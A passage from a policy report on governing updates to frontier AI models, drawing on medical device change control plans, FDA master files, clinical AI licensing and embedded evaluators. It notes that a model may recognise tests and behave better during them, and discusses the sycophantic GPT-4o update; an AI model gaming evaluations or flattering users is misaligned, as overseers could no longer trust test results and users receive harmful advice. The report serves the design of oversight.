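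Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code of practice, which lists further training, new tools and more computing power per answer as examples of changes that may require an updated report. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Of the rules in the table, the code comes closest to a change control plan, because a company must finish its assessment before it releases a deliberate change that requires an updated report. However, the company initially decides whether a change requires one, and the full report goes to the AI Office rather than to customers. The Act separately requires suppliers to keep documentation current for companies that build on their models, which is more useful to a medical developer. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide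 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US framework comes from an executive order of June 2026, which explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement. In practice, the government has still intervened in model releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders cannot check whether an update counts as a release. Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December. The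 most important provision for updates may be the approval that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require before an advanced model is released. Its effect would depend heavily on which new versions need approval.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

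OpenAI followed in November, working with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each within an agreed scope. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that they publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Releases are now frequent enough for a delay to matter. If OpenAI replaces its flagship every 75 days and a report comes out two months after the model, customers will have about two weeks to use the report before the next model arrives.

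An evaluator inside the company could see evidence that is left out of system cards. OpenAI did not disclose its testers' unease about the April 2025 update until after withdrawing it. An evaluator with access to the release discussion might have asked why the company was overriding that unease, and might also learn of unannounced changes to prompts and serving. Whether that happens depends on the agreed scope of the evaluator's work and on what staff are willing to share.

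These organisations mainly study dangerous abilities, deception and the inner workings of models, so they could easily miss a decline in the quality of advice about low blood sugar. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates their authority, since bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while these evaluators work by agreement with the company they examine.

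## Change control plans for frontier model updates

A medical device maker with a predetermined change control plan has to choose a pass mark for an update before it sees the test results. Evaluators inside an AI company can watch it decide whether to release an update, but they cannot make it set a pass mark in advance. A similar plan for frontier models is attractive because they change more often than most medical devices and reach far more people, but each part of the plan relies on some feature of medical devices that a general-purpose model may lack.

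| Part of the plan | Its work for a device | Possible replacement for a general-purpose model | Does the replacement do the same work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Shows which errors matter and which changes go too far | A list of high-stakes uses and protected behaviours | Partly, since it sets no limit on use |
| Description of modifications | Restricts the plan to a few testable changes | Classes of update, defined by what the developer alters | Partly, since similar alterations can have very different effects |
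| Modification protocol | Fixes the data, tests and pass marks in advance | The same, with more tests of behaviour | Mostly, unless the model recognises the tests |
| Impact assessment | Weighs benefits against risks for the device's patients | A comparison across many groups of users | Poorly, since one group may gain while another comes to harm |
| Authorising body | Can reject a weak plan and punish departures from it | Public promises, outside evaluators and laws on severe risks | No |

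### Unlisted uses and unplanned abilities

UpDoc's software adjusts insulin, so a reviewer can ignore its performance on unrelated tasks. People rely on a general-purpose model for almost everything it can do, and most updates will make it worse at something. Even if an update affects none of 200 uses that the developer measures, tests at the 5% level will show about ten apparent changes, half of them declines. A rule that nothing may get worse would therefore block nearly every update. A rule based on the average score would allow an update that improved programming but gave worse advice about overdoses.

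A workable substitute for an intended use is a short list of high-stakes uses, such as medicine doses and conversations with suicidal users, plus behaviours that matter in every use, such as sycophancy and inventing facts. Reviewers can use the list, as they would an intended use, to tell which failures count. But the list doesn't limit what people use the model for. A parent can ask a chatbot about a child's insulin today, whereas a device maker that wants to treat children as well as adults has to go back to the FDA.

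Describing the changes is also harder, because a developer can describe the training it plans but not every ability that will result. For example, *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general-purpose models on retinal images without adapting them to the task, and attributed the models' success to relevant knowledge they had probably picked up from vast training data. A developer could release such a model to improve its performance on office work without ever learning that it can also read eye scans.

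A change control plan for a frontier model needs to include a search for new abilities after training, and a rule that the update moves into a stricter class if testers find a significant one. The search will always be incomplete, because testers have to think of an ability before they can look for it.

### Tests that the model may recognise

The modification protocol is the part of a medical device's change control plan that transfers best to frontier models. A frontier developer can keep test data away from its training teams, write down pass marks and compare each version with the last one and the original, much as a device maker does. But unlike software that reads lung scans, a language model that recognises a test might behave better during it, and could then meet a pass mark in testing and miss it in use.

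Replaying real conversations, with the users' permission, gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. This works less well for agents, because testers cannot let an agent delete a company's real files. They build a simulated workplace instead, which the model may recognise as simulated. The plan should therefore require testers to report how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test. If it does so more often than the previous version's did, an unchanged score is weaker evidence that the model still behaves the same way.

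### Benefits for some users and harm to others

The patients who bear a device's risks are usually the ones it might help, which makes an impact assessment possible. But an update to a general-purpose model might save ten million programmers an hour a month and give 200 people in a crisis a worse reply. A company that judges updates by total user satisfaction will release it. The plan should instead limit severe harm regardless of benefits elsewhere, and someone other than the developer should help set the limit.

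If 500 million people use a model each week and it seriously harms one in a million of them, it harms 500 people a week. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is lower than this would take three million test conversations without such harm. Pre-release tests can rule out a large decline in a listed behaviour, but the developer has to look for rare harms during a gradual release.

### No regulator to approve the plan

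The FDA's power over change control plans covers only medical devices. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". No other US agency has a general power to approve updates to frontier models.

*Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* contrasts the US approach to medical AI, which is built on planned changes and evidence from use, with the EU approach, which emphasizes pre-market duties, traceability and accountability. But the EU does not approve updates to general-purpose models in advance either.

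A developer could still publish a plan voluntarily. Covington notes that device plans also began before the law provided for them. But FDA could already keep those devices off the market, and no such power would back a voluntary plan for a frontier model.

### A plan for the product or for the model

A deployer, the company that builds a product on someone else's model, can avoid several of these problems. The diabetes assistant has one intended use, a regulator and a list of emergencies it must recognise, so its developer can write an ordinary device plan. Alon Bergman, a health economist who has proposed licensing clinical AI, makes a related point in an interview with Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute. He says reviewing the model puts oversight at the wrong level for autonomous clinical AI, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

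The deployer of a frontier model cannot see or control its training. Hall Render notes that a foundation model may determine when a device refuses to answer, how it formats its output and how its versions change, while the device's sponsor may have little access to information about the model. Deployers also repeat each other's work. If 100 companies each spend 250 hours checking the same new model, together they spend 25,000 hours, partly on finding the same faults.

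The model's developer can find a fault once and correct it before any of the companies that deploy the model receive the update. But it cannot test all their prompts and response libraries, so its change control plan would supplement theirs. If only one plan is possible, the deployer's is the better choice because it covers a defined use and a regulator can enforce it.

The deployer's plan works only if the supplier keeps each version unchanged and gives enough notice before retiring it. Running an old model uses chips that could run a newer one, so a supplier might reasonably charge for keeping a version available for a long time.

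### Foundation model master files

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests a foundation model master file, in which a developer would give FDA confidential information about its model that deployers lack. A device maker could refer to the file in its own submission if the developer agreed. Arnold & Porter adds that platform providers, which offer access to models, could also submit master files.

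In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc of the law firm Morrison Foerster compared the idea to FDA's system for drug ingredients. A gel capsule maker may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy the capsule, but FDA has to know what is in it.

The left column below lists what FDA would want in a file, according to Innolitics. The questions on the right are invented examples for the diabetes assistant.

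| Contents | Question that a reviewer could answer |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Does the model process speech directly, or does other software first turn it into text? |
| Origin of the training data | Did the data include a public medical test that the assistant's developer used? |
| Known failures in healthcare | Does the model confuse the two common units for blood sugar? |
| Benchmark results by subgroup | Is it less accurate in Spanish? |
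| Guardrails | Do the supplier's filters block questions about overdoses? |
| Commitments to announce updates | Is the notice long enough to retest the assistant? |
| Availability of audit logs | Could an investigator reconstruct a harmful conversation? |

FDA would receive these answers, but the assistant's developer might not. The developer could cite a file that describes a failure it does not know about, and FDA's reviewers would have to ask for a suitable test without revealing why.

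Filing would not authorise the model for any device use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. This makes sense because the same model might book appointments in one product and extract insulin doses in another, so a judgment about the model alone could not settle whether either is safe.

Developers may decide not to file. FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical device makers probably account for a small share of a frontier developer's sales, and a written list of known failures could help someone suing the developer. A promise to announce every update also limits how fast the developer can release them. A developer that replaces its flagship model every 75 days would have to revise its file about five times a year.

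Innolitics thinks a file could attract customers who want the developer to help them through FDA review. That prospect seems more likely to persuade a health company to submit one than a company with a billion users. If developers only submit what they already publish in system cards, the files will add little.

A master file could be more useful if the developer included its own change control plan. FDA could not approve that plan but could consider it when deciding how much testing a device needs. But if the developer then broke the plan, the device maker would have to deal with FDA while the developer went on selling its model.

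### A sample plan for a developer

Suppose a frontier developer names 20 protected behaviours, including sycophancy, inventing facts and failing to report an obstacle. It also collects 3,000 high-stakes cases, in which a bad reply could kill or seriously injure someone. It keeps one earlier model as a fixed reference version. Its plan might divide updates into three classes:

| | Serving change | Behaviour change | New model |
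|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | New chips, faster serving software | New system prompt, default settings or filters; further training | A newly trained base model, a new tool, or any update with a significant new ability |
| Tests | 10,000 prompts on both versions, including long and resumed conversations | 10,000 prompts for each protected behaviour, all high-stakes cases, and a week with 20 expert testers | All tests for a behaviour change, plus outside tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards |
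| Stop the release if | The versions disagree more often than two runs of the old version do | A protected behaviour could be more than two percentage points worse than in the last version or the reference version, any high-stakes case shows a confirmed new failure, or three testers object in writing | Any of those happens, a safeguard that used to work fails, or the outside testers have not finished |
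| Who signs | An engineer from another team | The head of safety, who does not report to the product team | The head of safety, a committee of the board and an outside evaluator |
| Release | 1% of users for a day, then everyone | 1% for three days, 10% for four, 50% for a week, then everyone | The same stages over four weeks |
| Old version | Ready to restore for a week | Ready to restore for 30 days | Available to business customers for a year |

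An update's class depends on what the developer changes, regardless of the version number. If staff disagree about the class, the stricter one applies. The reduction in Claude Code's default reasoning effort would have counted as a behaviour change, even though nobody retrained the model.

The two-point limit applies to the less favourable end of the 95% confidence interval. If the old version is sycophantic in 5% of replies, testing each version on 10,000 prompts measures the difference to within about 0.6 percentage points. An update that leaves the rate unchanged then almost always passes, and one that raises it by three points almost always fails.

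A stricter one-point limit would block too many harmless updates. An unchanged model would pass each test about 90% of the time, but if the tests were independent, it would pass all 20 only about 12% of the time. Under the looser limit, an update that is one point worse will usually pass, but three such updates in a row would fail the comparison with the reference version.

Checking 20 behaviours requires grading 200,000 new replies. Other models would have to grade most of them, and humans would plant bad replies to check the graders. Experts could read the 3,000 high-stakes replies. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for each of the 20 testers.

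To return to the old version, the developer would follow these steps:

1. Any senior member of the safety team on duty can order the return alone, without asking the product team.
2. Engineers move all users back within 24 hours, starting with the affected function.
3. The company tells its business customers at once, since their products may have changed too.
4. The update cannot go out again until it has passed every test and everyone has signed again.

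The company should rehearse its change control plan every few months. No part of the plan works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies, so all the protection has to come from the tests before release.

### The GPT-4o update under the sample plan

The sample plan would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025 if it had listed sycophancy among the protected behaviours. Users noticed the change within days, so it was almost certainly larger than two percentage points. A list based on OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour would have included sycophancy. But a plan that only set strict pass marks for the company's existing tests might well have let the update through.

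The testers' unease would have been a second chance to stop the update, because three written objections would have been enough, even if nobody could name the fault. We don't know whether three testers were uneasy enough to object in writing.

The plan's slower release would have limited the damage. Only 1% of users, or about five million people, would have had the update during the first three days, whereas everyone actually had it by the second day.

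A small release might not have revealed the problem, because users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the update. The plan therefore also needs someone to read a sample of conversations for harm, and a rule that no signal used to train the model can count in favour of its release.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Another way to govern changing medical AI is to license it as states license doctors. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose this in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* because the FDA's device framework has mostly cleared tools for narrow tasks, while people already use large language models to support diagnosis and treatment. According to a table of their proposal published by Penn LDI, the AI would first take a national examination and complete a supervised pilot, like a doctor's residency, at an accredited centre. The licence would specify which functions the system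 may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.

Each year the system would be retested on updated benchmarks and its clinical performance reported. A board could put it on probation, require a repair or revoke its licence, and the public could look up every disciplined system. Liability would depend on autonomy, with the supervising clinician and institution liable for restricted or higher-risk functions and the developer for more autonomous ones. Provider groups would probably resist making clinicians and institutions liable because, as Vaidya reported, they told FDA that developers should be responsible for safety and performance.

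Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and then work under supervision. Its licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers, and its certification would bind the states.

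Licensing would give frontier models the authorising body they lack, at least for clinical work, and would tie approval to a defined use. It would work less well for updates. A doctor who passes an examination in January is much the same in June, but a developer that replaces its model every 75 days would do so four or five times between annual renewals. The examination would not help much, since strong models have passed such tests for years and both the old and new versions would probably pass. A licence therefore needs a change control plan that includes tests for new failures.

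*Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), TU Dresden's summary of a Nature Medicine article by Oscar Freyer and colleagues at the university, presents professional-style qualification as a long-term option. In the short term, regulators could decline to enforce some requirements. Companies could later choose a voluntary pathway in which regulators keep reviewing data from actual use, and a company that misbehaved would have to return to the ordinary process. This pathway suits products that change often, but it relies on regulators noticing harm quickly, which is difficult when the harm is rare.

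US states may act first. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would license clinical AI according to its role and the seriousness of the condition. It also says that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human clinicians. Bergman would rather states regulate matters such as supervision and insurance coverage than certify clinical competence. A single national standard has a clear advantage for updates, because a developer with 50 state licences might need 50 approvals for one new version.

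### Amodei's assessment and waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules for frontier models in every field. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers need to slow down. The essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

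- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
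- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period.
- Legislation moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Under a proposed waiting period, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version for itself.

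Unlike a device-style plan, this proposal gives someone veto power and applies before release. It needs to apply before release because a frontier model could cause serious damage while only its developer's staff are using it, whereas a device can hardly injure patients before anyone uses it on them.

The proposal would do little about an update like GPT-4o's. The mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, but not sycophancy. An update to an existing model might not count as a new frontier model. The waiting period also would not have delayed the public release of the GPT-4o update, since it restricts only the use of a model for AI research.

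Gould and Bostock doubt that the waiting period would slow AI progress much. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. What testers can do during the wait matters more for change control. Sixty days would be enough for all the tests in the sample plan if the outside evaluators got access on the first day.

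Congress may not pass such a law soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

### Objections to the transfer

Formal plans can delay urgent repairs. If a fault seriously harms 500 people a week, a two-week release schedule could mean hundreds more injuries after the developer has a fix. An emergency route would avoid most of this delay by letting the developer switch off a function, restore the old version or add a narrow filter at once, and complete the usual tests afterwards. Those tests still matter because even a narrow filter can block reasonable questions. To keep ordinary updates from going out as emergencies, the developer should have to publish every use of this route.

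Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. If experts charge $100 an hour, reading the high-stakes cases costs $50,000 per update, or $600,000 a year for monthly updates. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a start-up might release fewer improvements or give up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly calibrated framework for medical AI could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools.

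Sharing the tests would reduce the cost. Innolitics reads FDA's paper as open to a common examination instead of a separate test set for each company. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, as California does for some of its requirements, but they should define "small" by the number of users, because ten people can release a model that millions rely on.

The objection about who sets the thresholds is harder to answer. Device makers also propose their own pass marks, and FDA accepted a generous ten-point margin for the lung scan software, but it could have refused. A frontier developer that writes its own plan can choose limits it is sure to meet. Its interests may also shape the law. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if the model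 threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That threshold may suit a biological weapon, but an update that killed 40 people would not meet it.

Publishing the thresholds before testing would help, because outsiders could criticise lax ones and see if the company later changed them. Embedded evaluators could check that the company applied them. But neither measure can replace a body with the power to reject the plan, and until one exists, a developer's plan is best regarded as a detailed promise.

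A plan could also make people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. "Passed all 20 tests" sounds reassuring, even if the model recognised half of them and nobody tested advice about insulin. The medical precedent is a reason for caution, since few authorised AI devices have trials showing that they help patients. Developers should therefore publish a list of untested uses alongside their results, and deployers should still run their own tests.

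The law can also stop developers from using a passed test as an excuse. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a developer that knew about a dangerous new failure and released the update anyway could not defend itself just by showing that the failure was not on its list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, despite considering Anthropic's own safety practices woefully inadequate, but adds that liability alone is not enough.
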